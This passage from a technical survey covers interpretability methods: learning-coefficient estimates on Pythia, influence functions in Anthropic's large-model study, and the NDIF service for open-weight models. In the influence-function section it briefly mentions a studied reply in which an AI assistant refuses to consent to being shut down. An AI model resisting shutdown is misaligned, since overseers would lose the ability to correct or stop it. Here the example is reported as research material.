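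By 2026, researchers had run these tests on Pythia models with up to 6.9 billion parameters, and George Wang, Elizabeth Donoway and Daniel Murfet had run them on a reward model with 9 billion. Those models are a respectable size for research on models' internals, but much smaller than Llama 3.1 405B, on which Prakash and colleagues tested causal abstraction.

The Pythia study, by Urdshals and colleagues, came from Timaeus and the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that also funded it. They had no true value of the coefficient to compare with, so they used compressibility, which should vary with it. If many nearby settings are equally good, rounding the parameters coarsely should do little harm. In their theory, the number of bits needed per parameter grows in proportion to λ.

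To test this, they rounded each parameter to one of a limited number of evenly spaced values and searched for the smallest number that kept the rise in loss within 0.5. They repeated this at checkpoints between steps 2,000 and 90,000 of training, leaving out later ones because the original runs seemed unstable. Checkpoints with higher estimated coefficients needed finer rounding. Over much of training the relationship was close to linear, with R² of 0.98 or more, although the fits exclude some checkpoints. This check needs little compute because the researcher only has to round the parameters and run the model.

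The agreement is encouraging, but it is weaker evidence than an R² of 0.98 would normally be. In most of these models, the estimated coefficient and the numerical precision the model needs both rise steadily during training, so any other steadily rising quantity would also line up with compressibility. The paper's plots against training step look much like its plots against the coefficient. Ruling out a shared trend as the explanation would require comparing models at the same stage of training, or testing whether unusually large jumps in the coefficient coincide with unusually large jumps in the precision needed. The results also varied with the type of compression. When the team simplified the weight matrices instead of rounding the parameters, the relationship flattened late in training for the largest model.

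Urdshals and colleagues acknowledge that the mathematical conditions under which SGLD samples correctly don't all hold for neural networks. In theory, nβ shouldn't affect the estimate, but in practice it does, and the only value with a theoretical justification was too unstable to use. Comparisons between checkpoints may well be meaningful, but one shouldn't read much into the size of any particular estimate.

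### A test against a known mechanism

Ji and colleagues, three computer scientists at the University of California, Los Angeles, identified two further gaps in the work on large models. Earlier researchers had no independently established mechanism to compare the learning coefficient with. They also hadn't separated the coefficient from Fisher information, an older measure of how sharply a model's predictions change when its parameters move. Fisher information describes the curvature of the loss around the trained parameters. If the learning coefficient adds nothing to what researchers can learn from curvature, they could do without the newer theory.

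The team chose a task with a known solution, continuing strings of nested brackets such as "( [ ] )". An algorithm can do this by keeping a stack, a list of the brackets still open. Pythia-1B is only moderately good at the task. When the next symbol was a closing bracket, its top guess was correct 59.5% of the time. Most of its errors came from preferring to open another bracket, which was usually legal too. When limited to the four closing brackets, it was right 86% of the time.

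They first used interventions on activations to work out how the model does it. They switched off each of the model's 144 components (128 attention heads and 16 MLPs) in turn and traced what the important ones read and wrote. They found a circuit of 26 components in five stages, which encode the current symbol, update the stack, read off the type of bracket required, turn it into a closing bracket, and adjust the final prediction. On new strings, removing the directions that hold the stack cut accuracy from 61.4% to 14.8%, while removing the same number of random directions left it between 58.4% and 62.6%, so the model does seem to use this circuit.

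The researchers next checked whether SGLD stays near the trained model. They defined a safe region in which the model's predictions barely change, then ran the sampler with standard settings on five components and on the whole model, at four checkpoints. None of the chains finished inside the region. Even with the smaller step size, a typical weight moved by about three times its magnitude. The estimated coefficient was negative for at least 21 of the 24 combinations of component and checkpoint, which the true coefficient cannot be. The checkpoints weren't at a minimum of the bracket loss, so the noisy steps had partly fine-tuned the model on brackets and lowered its loss. When the researchers increased the pull enough to keep a chain inside the region, the loss had almost no influence on where the chain went.

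This doesn't refute the estimates of Urdshals and colleagues, because Ji and colleagues didn't test the same setup. Urdshals and colleagues sampled with ordinary training text, for which a checkpoint should be closer to a minimum, and used adaptive steps and a stronger pull toward the trained model. But nobody has shown that their chains stay close to that model.

### How much is left beyond curvature

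To avoid the problem, Ji and colleagues moved one component at a time by small random amounts and used only draws inside the safe region. For each draw, they computed the true loss and the loss predicted from curvature alone. They also calculated how curvature was distributed over directions for all 144 components at all 154 checkpoints.

In the typical case, effects beyond curvature made up only 0.032% of the estimate at the strongest setting where the team measured them directly. This is awkward for singular learning theory, which is supposed to matter because the loss around a neural network isn't a simple bowl.

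The experiment did not reach a true λ for any component of Pythia-1B, though each may have one. Ji and colleagues prove that under certain conditions λ is exactly half the number of directions the data constrain. A defender could argue that the theory's main point survives, because this number is what matters and the curvatures already contain it. However, as Ji and colleagues made the measurement more sensitive, it picked up ever flatter directions and the estimate kept growing.

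The comparison with the circuit was also mixed. At the end of training, components with higher estimates tended to be the ones whose removal changed the predictions most (a rank correlation of 0.64). On brackets in natural text, the correlation fell to 0.16, though the team hadn't worked out the circuit for those. Both correlations also depended on the units chosen for the parameters, rising to 0.86 and 0.56 when the researchers moved all weights by the same absolute amount. The theoretical coefficient doesn't depend on units, so this is another sign that the estimate also measures something else.

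The comparison over time matters more for monitoring. For each component, the researchers correlated the change in a geometric measure between consecutive checkpoints with the change in the effect of removing that component. They adjusted for overall loss, weight size and training step. As a control, they replaced the component's own effect with the median effect across the model.

| Measure | All 144 components | The 26 in the circuit | Control: model-wide median |
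|---|---|---|---|
| Total curvature | 0.51 | 0.56 | 0.50 |
| Count of constrained directions | 0.40 | 0.09 | 0.13 |
| Curvature when scaling the component's output | 0.97 | 0.80 | 0.12 |

Total curvature tracks a component's importance, but it tracks the model-wide trend almost as well, so it provides little information about any particular component. The count, which is the measure closest to the learning coefficient, is specific to each component, but it nearly fails to track importance for the components in the circuit, the only ones whose roles the team had established. Ji and colleagues think that a circuit component becomes more important by using the same directions more strongly, which wouldn't change the count.

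The figure of 0.97 isn't surprising, because the measure comes from turning a component's output up or down by a tiny amount, and removing the component means reducing that output to zero. The measure requires neither singular learning theory nor sampling.

One result favoured the older method. The SGLD estimates from outside the safe region tracked the model's growing ability to represent the distance to the last open bracket, with an adjusted correlation of 0.46, and none of the more careful measures did. That association vanished for changes between neighbouring checkpoints, so it would be of little use for dating when the ability appeared. SGLD may still produce a helpful signal without measuring λ.

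Ji and colleagues have filled both gaps for one model and one artificial task. They separated the estimate from curvature and found that little was left, and when they compared the estimate with a real mechanism, it mostly followed a general trend. They measured only individual components, so the whole-model coefficients of the larger Pythia models remain unchecked.

### What a repeat on a larger model would take

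Ji and colleagues list the US National Science Foundation, two other federal agencies and several companies, including Amazon and Google, among their funders. They don't say what hardware they used or who provided it. A rough count of the operations in their protocol suggests 4,000 to 10,000 H100-hours, much of it due to 64-bit arithmetic, which is about fifteen times slower than 16-bit on an H100. By the 6PD formula, training Pythia-1B from scratch takes about 1,250 H100-hours, so checking the theory this thoroughly probably took more compute than training the model.

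The 6.9-billion-parameter Pythia has about seven times as many components, and each measurement would take about seven times as much compute, so a full repeat would need roughly fifty times as much. No university group is likely to pay for that. A sample of 33 components at ten checkpoints would need only about 500 H100-hours, or five days on four H100s, but a group would first have to work out and test the model's bracket circuit by hand. Rerunning the SGLD chains of Urdshals and colleagues on the same model, and checking whether its predictions stay the same along the chains, would take only a few GPU-hours. This would settle whether the largest published Pythia estimates describe the neighbourhood of the trained model at all.

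## Influence functions, from robust statistics: tests that need gradients and retraining

Influence functions estimate which training documents made a model more likely to produce a particular output, whereas the learning coefficient describes a whole model or one of its components. If a chatbot objects to being shut down, for example, its developers would like to know whether it is copying lines from science fiction or has learned something more general. The estimate requires gradients for the output and for every document under consideration, and testing it directly requires retraining the model.

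### The formula

Frank Hampel introduced influence functions to statistics in 1974, and Koh and Liang brought them to deep learning in 2017. The derivation starts from parameters θ* that minimize a model's average loss over N training documents. Adding a document z with a small weight ε shifts the best parameters by Δθ.

At a minimum, the gradient is zero. Moving away from θ* by Δθ changes the gradient of the average loss from zero to about HΔθ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives that describes how the loss curves. At the new minimum, this has to cancel the gradient from the added document:

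HΔθ + ε∇L(z) = 0, so Δθ = −εH⁻¹∇L(z)

Let f be the log-probability of the output. Its change is its own gradient times Δθ. Adding one copy of the document means setting ε = 1/N, which gives

change in f ≈ −(1/N) ∇fᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

A model with one parameter shows what each factor does. Suppose the model predicts y = θx with loss ½(y − θx)², and 100 training examples have given it a slope of θ* = 2. The Hessian is the average of x², say 4. A new example has x = 1 and y = 5. The model predicts 2, so the gradient of the loss is −(5 − 2) × 1 = −3. Let f be the model's prediction at x = 10, whose gradient is 10. The formula gives

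−(1/100) × 10 × (1/4) × (−3) = 0.075

so the prediction should rise from 20 to 20.075. Refitting the line with all 101 examples gives 20.0748.

If the average of x² had been 16, the same example would have moved the prediction only a quarter as far, because the existing data would have constrained the slope more tightly. The inverse Hessian accounts for this. Without it, the score only measures how similar two gradients are. Researchers use this version, which takes less compute, as a baseline.

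### What neural networks break

The derivation assumes that a single parameter setting minimizes the loss, that training reached it, and that the loss curves upwards in every direction from there. Neural networks violate all three assumptions. They have many equally good settings, a central point in singular learning theory, so the curvature is zero in some directions and the formula divides by zero. Developers also stop training before the loss reaches a minimum, so the loss may curve downwards in some directions, and there the formula predicts a shift the wrong way.

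In 2022, Juhan Bae and others showed that influence functions for neural networks come closer to answering a different question. They start from the trained parameters θˢ and look for the parameters θ that minimize

(change in the model's outputs on its training data) + εL(z) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²

The solution is the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF), which describes how the trained model would change if it were adjusted to fit the document slightly better, with a penalty for changes to its other outputs and its parameters. The formula replaces H with G + λI. The matrix G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, approximates the curvature and is never negative, and the damping λ prevents division by zero. In the one-parameter model, setting λ to 0.4 would raise the divisor from 4 to 4.4 and lower the predicted change from 0.075 to 0.068.

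The PBRF is always defined, but it doesn't measure what developers usually want to know, which is what the model would be like if it had never seen the document. A document that helped form a new mechanism early in training could have a large effect that no calculation around the final parameters would detect.

### A curvature matrix small enough to invert

For a model with 52 billion parameters, the matrix G has 2.7 × 10²¹ entries, too many to store, let alone invert. Older methods avoid storing it by working towards the answer in steps. One of them, LiSSA, often needs thousands of steps, each taking at least as much compute as a gradient, and it has to start again for every output.

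Grosse, Bae and colleagues (2023), in *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions*, used an approximation called EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature). It treats each layer separately, ignoring how parameters in different layers interact. Even then, a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs has 4 million parameters, so its block of G has 16 trillion entries. EK-FAC also assumes that the layer's inputs are statistically independent of the gradients at its outputs. The block then factors into a 1,000 × 1,000 matrix for the inputs and a 4,000 × 4,000 matrix for the output gradients, which together have 17 million entries.

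The independence assumption is only roughly true, so EK-FAC adds a correction. It uses the two small matrices to choose a new set of axes for the layer's parameters, measures how much real gradients vary along each axis, and uses these 4 million measurements as the curvatures. Inverting the matrix then means dividing by each curvature plus λ. The researcher does this fitting once per model, and each further output takes only some matrix multiplications. For this layer, the method has to store 21 million numbers on top of the 4 million parameters. Grosse and colleagues had to split the small matrices again to save memory on their largest model. They also left out the attention layers and computed influence only through the MLP layers, which hold most of the parameters.

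EK-FAC doesn't reduce the other large computation, which is calculating a gradient for every candidate document. Doing this for all the training data takes as much compute as training the model. Grosse and colleagues tried searching only the 10,000 sequences that shared the most distinctive words with the query (the prompt and output under study), but this misses any influence that doesn't depend on shared words. They also compressed the gradients of many queries, held them all in memory, and compared each training gradient with all of them before discarding it. This let them search at least 10 million sequences of 512 tokens, which is still a small part of the training data.

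### Toronto researchers at Anthropic

The study's three core research contributors, Roger Grosse, Juhan Bae and Cem Anil, worked on it at Anthropic while affiliated with the University of Toronto and the Vector Institute, a Canadian AI research centre. They brought much of the theory. Grosse had co-invented the basic version of EK-FAC in 2015, and Bae had led the work on the PBRF. Anthropic contributed four language models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters, along with their training data and engineers who could run experiments at that size. Until then, no one had computed influence functions for a model larger than an image model with 300 million parameters.

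The team checked EK-FAC against the PBRF on small standard datasets and on the 810-million-parameter model, using 500 training examples at a time. EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did, in far less time, and better than plain gradient similarity did. For the language model, the PBRF was an approximation that the team computed with many optimization steps. The team did not make this comparison on the three larger models, so nobody has checked the scores for the 52-billion-parameter model. They also did not retrain any of the four models, which they said would be prohibitively expensive, so nobody has checked how well the PBRF predicts the effect of retraining them.

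The scores did reveal a striking change with model size. One query was a reply in which an AI assistant refuses to consent to being shut down. For the smallest model, the 20 most influential sequences shared short phrases with the reply, such as "continue existing", but had little to do with its meaning. For the largest, the top sequence came from a novel in which the computer Hal pleads with the crew to stay, and the next described a man close to dying of thirst in a desert. For an arithmetic problem about selling hair clips, the smallest model's top sequences included a legal dispute over the clips on a lift cable, while the largest model's included worked mathematics. In the smallest model, English texts had almost no influence on Korean or Turkish translations of a query, but their influence grew with model size.

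Grosse and colleagues took this as evidence that larger models generalize more abstractly. That is plausible, especially since influence across languages rose gradually over the four model sizes. But a text can look relevant to a human reader without having affected the model. The team also excluded sequences whose influence was concentrated on a few tokens, because these often looked irrelevant and the team didn't know whether such results were errors. Excluding them makes the remaining examples look more sensible.

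Other results bear on whether such rankings would be useful. In the 52-billion-parameter model, adding one copy of a sequence rarely raised a reply's log-probability by more than 0.1 (about a 10% increase in probability), so replies seemed to come from a great many documents, each with a small effect. Surprisingly, a sequence had a clear influence only if the words related to the prompt came before those related to the answer. For the prompt "The first President of the United States was", a text that mentions George Washington first and his office afterwards should have almost no influence.

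### What the company kept

Grosse and colleagues published their queries, formulas and many of the influential sequences, and anyone can now run EK-FAC with public software. But other groups can't reproduce the results, because Anthropic has not released the four models or their training data. Without these, they can't recompute a score, search the rest of the data, or delete the Hal passage and retrain. Details of the arrangement, such as whether Anthropic could have blocked publication, don't appear to be public, and there is no obvious way for another university to apply for the same access.

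Even inside the company, the researchers studied four research models rather than the ones behind Claude, the system people were using. The four were also smaller than the assistant that had written many of the replies. The team chose them because of how much compute the calculation needs. The researchers traced influence only through the first stage of training and left out the fine-tuning that turns a language model into an assistant.

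University groups have since worked on that last gap with public models. A team led from Zhejiang University extended the formula to trace a fine-tuned model's answers back to its original training data (Bao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025, *Scalable Multi-Stage Influence Function for Large Language Models via Eigenvalue-Corrected Kronecker-Factored Parameterization*). The extended formula has one inverse Hessian for each stage of training. The team applied it to dolly-v2-3b, an open-weight model with about 3 billion parameters, and found the MLP layers disproportionately important. This lends some support to Grosse and colleagues' decision to leave out attention.

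### Searching against retraining

The 6PD formula shows why researchers compute influence at model sizes where they can't check it. The table compares the time needed to compute gradients for a search of 10 million sequences with the time needed for a single retraining on 20 tokens per parameter, at the speed assumed earlier for an H100. The search figures leave out the time needed to fit EK-FAC.

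| Parameters | Search of 10 million sequences | One retraining |
|---|---|---|
| 810 million | 17 H100-hours | 55 H100-hours |
| 6.4 billion | 140 H100-hours | 3,400 H100-hours |
| 22 billion | 470 H100-hours | 40,000 H100-hours |
| 52 billion | 1,100 H100-hours | 225,000 H100-hours |

Compute for a search grows in proportion to the model's size, and compute for retraining grows with its square. Retraining to check one deletion takes about three times as much compute as the search at 810 million parameters and about 200 times as much at 52 billion. One retraining isn't really enough, since two runs on the same data can differ by chance.

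Later work on larger models has therefore used weaker checks. Laura Ruis and others applied EK-FAC to models with 7 and 35 billion parameters. *Under the Influence* (Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found documents supporting a fact among the 500 most influential for only 30 to 55% of factual questions. Without retraining, it is hard to tell whether the ranking missed the documents that taught the model the fact or the model learned it from less obvious ones.

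### Retraining from scratch

Sindlinger and colleagues, at the IT University of Copenhagen, designed a test where they knew more about where the model had learned something. They divided the training data into sentences with and without a certain property, then trained one model on all the sentences and another on only those without the property. If only the first model passed a test item, it had presumably learned the answer from the sentences with the property. They then computed influence scores for the first model and checked how many of the ten highest-ranked sentences had the property.

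They trained GPT-2-type models on 68 million to 5.6 billion tokens and studied four grammatical rules as well as facts about the world. To separate grammar from subject matter, they ranked sentences by how much more they supported a correct sentence, such as "The boy hurt himself", than an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt herself". For the models trained on the most data, the best results varied widely:

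| What the model had learned | Highest share of the top ten with the property |
|---|---|
| "There are few cars", not "There are all cars" | 86% |
| Word order in questions such as "Which girls ran?" | 51% |
| Words such as "anymore" that need a negative | 51% |
| "Himself" and "herself" | 30% |
| Facts, model trained on a mixed corpus | 35% |
| Facts, model trained on Wikipedia | 26% |

Keyword search found relevant sentences for "himself" and "herself" every time, but it was no better than the best influence method on the other rules and worse on facts. A simplified version of EK-FAC was the most consistent of the three influence methods. Many sentences without the property were still relevant, such as "The boy hurt his knee" for the rule about "himself", so a low score in the table does not always mean the method failed.

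The factual tests gave less clear results. The Wikipedia model gave correct answers for about 660 of the facts that its data supported. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed every sentence they could find that mentioned both halves of a fact, such as Warsaw and Poland, and in many cases sentences that mentioned only one. The retrained model still got roughly 400 of the 660 right. The filter probably missed some relevant sentences, and other answers may have come from guessing or inference. Retraining can therefore fail to establish where a model learned something, even when a group has the compute to do it.

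The project used 1,730 GPU-hours, including failed runs. The researchers estimate that repeating the reported experiments would take about 730 GPU-hours, or a little over a week on four GPUs, but this covers only one random seed per training run.

Dai, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Where's the Indirect Evidence?*, tested the rankings more directly by deleting the highest-ranked sentences. At Yale, they trained five small models, of 67 million parameters each, on about 2.4 million sentences from Wikipedia. For each of 15 grammatical phenomena, they ranked the sentences with EK-FAC, set aside those that contained the phenomenon itself, and removed the 60,000 most influential of the rest. They then retrained with the same starting parameters and data order, and tested the new model on sentence pairs they hadn't used for the ranking.

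Accuracy fell further than after removing 60,000 random sentences of similar length and word frequency, for every phenomenon and all five models. The median extra drop was about 12 percentage points, with a range of 3.2 to 44.4. Removing sentences that only shared vocabulary with the test lowered accuracy less. The effect was also specific, since removing the evidence for one phenomenon lowered accuracy on another by a median of only 0.3 points. This is good causal evidence that the rankings contain real information, though the largest drops came on phenomena that the original models hadn't learned well. Because the test removed 60,000 sentences at once, it provides little evidence about whether any single sentence's score is right.

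The design required about 250 retrainings. That is only about 200 H100-hours by the 6PD formula, but small models use a GPU inefficiently, so the true figure is probably several times higher. No group could retrain a model with 7 billion parameters 250 times.

### Retraining only the last stage

Fine-tuning uses much less data than the original training, so researchers can repeat it on larger models. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2026) did this at Peking University in *From Reweighting to Rewriting*, with four open-weight models of 1 to 7 billion parameters. They used EK-FAC to find the fine-tuning examples that most encouraged or discouraged a model from declining to answer unanswerable questions. One example that encouraged declining was a request for the social security number of Alice from Wonderland. They then either deleted the selected examples, about 2.5% of the data, or doubled their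 weight, and fine-tuned again from the same starting model.

The effects were weak and inconsistent, and some went in the opposite direction to the prediction. Changing the weights more strongly didn't help. But keeping the selected questions and rewriting their answers changed the models' behaviour in the intended direction, and by more than rewriting randomly chosen examples did. The ranking had found examples that mattered, but it didn't predict the effect of deleting them.

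Dai and colleagues also deleted about 2.5% of the data and saw clear effects. The findings may differ because their models started from random parameters, whereas Luo and colleagues fine-tuned models that had already been trained and may have learned then when to decline. If so, good results from retraining small models from scratch are a poor guide to how deleting data will affect fine-tuning.

Influence functions also work less well when many documents teach the same fact. In *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* (2026), Yu, Wang and colleagues at Northeastern University and MIT fine-tuned an open-weight model with 4 billion parameters on invented facts, such as that a function called f2 always returns v2. They therefore knew which documents had taught each fact. With one document per fact, EK-FAC ranked the right document first 70% of the time. With 50 documents per fact,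 45% of the right documents ranked in the top 50. Another method, TRAK, fell from about 90% to below 10%, while keyword search did well throughout because the invented names were distinctive.

The team traced much of the failure to the usual loss, whose gradient is proportional to 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives to the right token. A model that has learned a fact well gives its key token a probability near 1, so that token's gradient nearly disappears and less relevant tokens dominate the document's score. Yu and colleagues removed the 1 − p factor and counted only the highest-scoring tokens in each document. This raised the share of correct documents found by 35 to 72 percentage points across several methods. The correction takes little compute, and it matters for large models because their training data may state the same fact in thousands of documents. Grosse and colleagues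 used the usual loss to rank documents for large models, so their rankings may have missed some of the documents that state a fact most plainly.

### How data effects can change with size and stay the same

Grosse and colleagues found that the most influential documents changed greatly as models grew. At MIT, Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) reached a seemingly opposite conclusion in *Small-to-Large Generalization*. They trained language models of several sizes on ten different selections of data and measured their losses on six test sets. Data that gave a 57-million-parameter model a low loss generally did the same for a 760-million-parameter model, although the small model used 175 times less training compute. The relationship was weaker for 40-million-parameter models on two sets of factual questions, but it held on some tests where the small models did no better than guessing.

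A university group could study a small model and apply the results to a large one if this were true of influence in general, but the two studies changed different things. Khaddaj and colleagues replaced the whole training set, while Grosse and colleagues estimated the effect of adding one sequence. Suppose a collection contains three documents that improve a small model's test score by 3, 0 and 0 points, and a large model's by 0, 1 and 2. Adding the whole collection improves both models by 3 points, but the first document has the most influence on the small model and the third has the most on the large one. Similarly, a small model might learn about clips from the lift dispute and a large one from worked mathematics, and both would still do better with more of the collection containing them.

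They also measured different outcomes. An average loss over a test set includes many ordinary predictions, such as common words and grammar, that models of all sizes may learn from similar text. Grosse and colleagues studied individual replies, some chosen because they seemed to need abstract reasoning. For simple facts, such as how economists measure inflation, the most influential training sequences often contained the answer, even for their smallest model.

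In *Which Influence Are We Estimating?*, Li, Zhao and colleagues (2026) at Singapore Management University studied a simple image classifier for which they could compute influence almost exactly. The ranking of training examples by influence changed when they measured a different aspect of the output, when they removed an example instead of changing its weight, and when they let the model settle at a new minimum instead of taking one training step. Two rankings can therefore differ even when both are computed correctly.

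That doesn't fully reconcile the two results. Khaddaj and colleagues also ranked individual training images for image classifiers, and the most helpful images overlapped considerably across model sizes. On one large image dataset, rankings from models up to 1,000 times smaller predicted the largest model's losses almost as well as its own ranking did, with a correlation of 0.19 compared with 0.21. Both correlations are low, so this mostly shows that the small models' rankings came close to a poor standard. Still, it means that the influence of single examples doesn't always change with model size.

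The difference in model sizes might explain the rest. The largest language model in the MIT study had 760 million parameters, the most its academic budget allowed, and the smallest in Anthropic's study had 810 million. Rankings could be fairly stable up to about that size and change above it, and neither study would have detected this.

The Pythia suite covers both sides of that gap, and its training data are public. A university group could rank the same 10 million sequences for each model, which would take about 150 H100-hours for the 6.9-billion-parameter model. It could then repeat the last 7% of that model's training twice, once without the highest-ranked documents from that stretch and once without random ones. At the speed Khandelwal and colleagues measured, the two runs would take about 850 H100-hours, so the ranking and both runs would take about a week and a half on four H100s.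 This would check an influence ranking by retraining a model far larger than those of Dai and colleagues, though only for documents from late in training.

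## Large open-weight models and the National Deep Inference Fabric

Anthropic never released the models in its influence study, so other groups can look for the same effects only in open-weight models. The best of these now score as well as the best closed models did a few months ago. But the biggest open-weight models need dozens of GPUs just to load, and a typical university group has four. The National Deep Inference Fabric (NDIF), a service developed at Northeastern University, loads a large model once and lets many researchers experiment on it.

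### How far open-weight models trail

Epoch AI, a research organization that measures AI progress, combines results from many benchmarks into one score, the Epoch Capabilities Index. In May 2026 it estimated that the best open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of four months since January, or 8 points on the index. Its earlier estimate, for January 2023 to October 2025, was three months.

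Kimi K2.6, an open-weight model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, scored 151.6 in April 2026. That put it above GPT-5 (150.0, from August 2025), below Gemini 3 Pro (153.5, from November 2025) and well below GPT-5.5 Pro (159.4), which came out three days later. Epoch AI converted such scores into a time lag by taking the best open-weight model on each day and finding the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. It counted the open-weight model as level if that model scored higher in at least 5% of recalculations from randomly resampled benchmark results. This rule is generous to open-weight models, and the lag grew to six months when Epoch AI required a strictly higher score.

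The lag may be longer than six months. Epoch AI says that open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks, perhaps because their developers tune them harder for the public ones, and that leading companies don't always release their best models. *How far behind are open models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, estimates that public benchmarks understate the gap by almost a factor of two. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists a lag of six to seven months in cybersecurity and about seven months in reasoning about photographs of furniture assembly. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) found a lag of four to seven months in cybersecurity.

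For testing a theory, half a year hardly matters, since even the largest published test of causal abstraction used a model from 2024.

Open-weight models have also become much larger since then. In July 2026, Moonshot AI released the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters according to Yicai Global's *Moonshot AI Says Kimi K3 Is World's First Open-Source 3T-Class Model*. The French company Mistral released Mistral Large 4 in October, with about 1 trillion parameters, as Stanciuc reported in *Mistral releases open weights for its 1 trillion-parameter Large 4 model* (2026). Amazon's Ergo has 1.1 trillion, according to Mint's *Amazon launches Ergo*.

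### Memory for 70 billion, 405 billion and a trillion parameters

By the memory formula, at 16-bit precision and with the full 20% overhead, these models need the following numbers of 80 GB GPUs, such as H100s:

| Model | Parameters | Memory | With overhead | 80 GB GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 70 billion | 140 GB | 168 GB | 3 |
| Llama 3.1 405B | 405 billion | 810 GB | 972 GB | 13 |
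| Mistral Large 4 | about 1 trillion | 2,000 GB | 2,400 GB | 30 |
| Kimi K3 | 2.8 trillion | 5,600 GB | 6,720 GB | 84 |

Real setups come close to these figures. Ngotiaoco and Shad's guide, *Llama 3.1 405B multinode server*, uses 16 H100s, or two full servers of eight. It allows for texts of up to 128,000 tokens, and long texts take extra memory. For Ergo, the formula gives 2.2 TB before overhead, and the 16-bit download is 2.22 TB, according to eTeknix's *Amazon Reveal Ergo*. Mint reports that this version runs on 16 GPUs, but they would have to be newer models with at least 139 GB each, since 16 H100s hold only 1.28 TB.

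Storing each parameter in fewer bits saves a lot of memory. Ergo's default version uses about 4 bits per parameter and takes 626 GB, so ten H100s could hold it with room for overhead. The rounding changes the model slightly, which would matter to a researcher measuring how the loss responds to tiny changes in the parameters. It is probably harmless for swapping activations, and many of Ergo's users will run the rounded version anyway.

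Kimi K3 and Ergo are mixture-of-experts models. Each layer contains many small networks, called experts, and each token passes through only a few of them. Ergo sends a token through eight of the 256 experts in a layer, plus one that every token uses, so each token uses only 55 billion of its parameters. The computer still has to hold all 1.1 trillion in memory, because the next token may use different experts. Compared with Llama 3.1 405B, Ergo needs 2.7 times as much memory but only about a seventh of the compute per token. A university group that wants to run a few thousand prompts through such a model needs a lot of memory but very little computing time, so sharing the model with other groups works well.

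The design also complicates some tests. An interchange intervention inside an expert makes sense only if both prompts use that expert. If Ergo routed tokens to experts at random, a second prompt would use the same expert only about 3% of the time. Researchers can avoid this problem by swapping activations in the residual stream, which every token passes through.

### From a few lines of code to a shared model

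The researcher writes experiments for NDIF with NNsight, a free Python library. In an example from Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues, the researcher gives Llama 3.1 8B the prompt "The truth is the" and sets three neurons in one layer to 10. This makes the model reverse its meaning, for example by producing "lie" where it would have produced "truth". The experiment takes three lines of code, and NDIF handles it as follows:

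1. The researcher writes the change in PyTorch, the usual Python library for neural networks, inside a marked block. NNsight needs only an outline of the model, without its parameters, which it downloads from the model-sharing site Hugging Face.
2. Nothing runs yet. NNsight records the operations in the block as an intervention graph, a diagram of values and operations with arrows showing which operation uses which value. Some arrows take values out of the model's own computation and others put new values in. In this example, the graph puts 10 into three places and takes out the model's final output.
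3. NNsight converts the graph to text and sends it to NDIF, which passes it to the GPUs that hold the model. If the model is split across several GPUs, each gets the whole graph and applies it to its own slice of the parameters.
4. The model processes the prompt, and the researcher's operations run at the chosen points between the model's own steps.
5. NDIF returns only the values that the researcher marked for saving, here the output.

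The graph can't contain a loop. A researcher can't read a value at layer 20 and use it to change layer 10 in the same run, because layer 20 depends on layer 10.

Returning only the saved values greatly reduces the amount of data NDIF has to send. For each token, the residual stream of Llama 3.1 70B has 8,192 numbers at each of 80 layers, or 1.3 MB at 16 bits, so a 1,000-token text produces 1.3 GB. A researcher who swaps an activation often wants a single number, such as how much more likely the model is to output one name than another after the swap. NDIF can calculate that number on the servers that run the model and send back a few bytes.

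Researchers can run the same code on their own computer or on NDIF by changing one setting. A student can debug an experiment on a small model at home and then run it on a model 50 times larger without learning to split a model across machines. Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues suspect that having to learn this is one reason most interpretability papers study weak models.

### Why one copy is cheaper

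On an ordinary university cluster, a researcher reserves whole machines, loads a private copy of the model and keeps the GPUs until the job ends. The GPUs hold the parameters even while the researcher is reading results and thinking about what to try next.

Suppose a researcher swaps one activation at each of the 126 layers of Llama 3.1 405B, for 80 pairs of stories with 200 tokens per story. This takes 10,080 altered runs, or about 2 million tokens. At 2 FLOP per parameter per token, that is 1.6 × 10^18 FLOP, a little over one H100-hour. But holding the model in memory takes 13 H100s, and reserving them for an eight-hour day uses 104 H100-hours, so the GPUs would be idle about 99% of the time. Real code runs less efficiently than this estimate assumes, but even at a tenth of the speed, several other groups could use the same GPUs. Ten groups sharing one copy of the model would need 13 H100s,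 instead of the 130 needed for separate copies.

Researchers can share one copy of a model only if their experiments don't affect each other. NDIF applies each graph to a single run and leaves the original model unchanged, so the next request starts from the same parameters. Garçon, an earlier internal system at Anthropic, let researchers run any code on a large model. That made it unsafe for two people to share a copy, so each user needed a separate one.

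### Timings against clusters and Petals

Fiotto-Kaufman and colleagues timed NDIF with OPT, a suite of models from 125 million to 66 billion parameters. They ran activation patching, the same kind of swap as in causal abstraction, on 32 sentences like the one about Juana and Kristi. Loading time grew nearly in proportion to model size on an ordinary cluster node with four H100s, but was negligible on NDIF because the model was already loaded. Sending the experiment over the network added a roughly constant delay to the swap, but NDIF was still faster overall for models with 3 billion parameters or more.

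A researcher who works with a model all afternoon loads it only once, though, and loading Llama 3.1 8B took about six seconds, so a group that already has the GPUs saves little time. The larger benefit, which loading times don't measure, goes to groups without GPUs.

In a comparison with Petals, a system in which volunteers each host a few layers of a large model, NDIF was about equally fast when the researcher only wanted the model's output, but much faster when the researcher wanted to change an activation. Petals had to send the activations to the researcher's computer to be changed and then sent back, whereas NDIF made the change on the server.

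This comparison ran private copies of both systems on a single GPU, over a network that carried about 60 MB per second. It therefore shows the advantage of keeping activations on the server, but not how either system performs with a model spread over many machines. None of these timings include the wait when many people want the same model at once. That wait is the main drawback of sharing, and it is likely to be longest for the largest models.

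### The service in 2026

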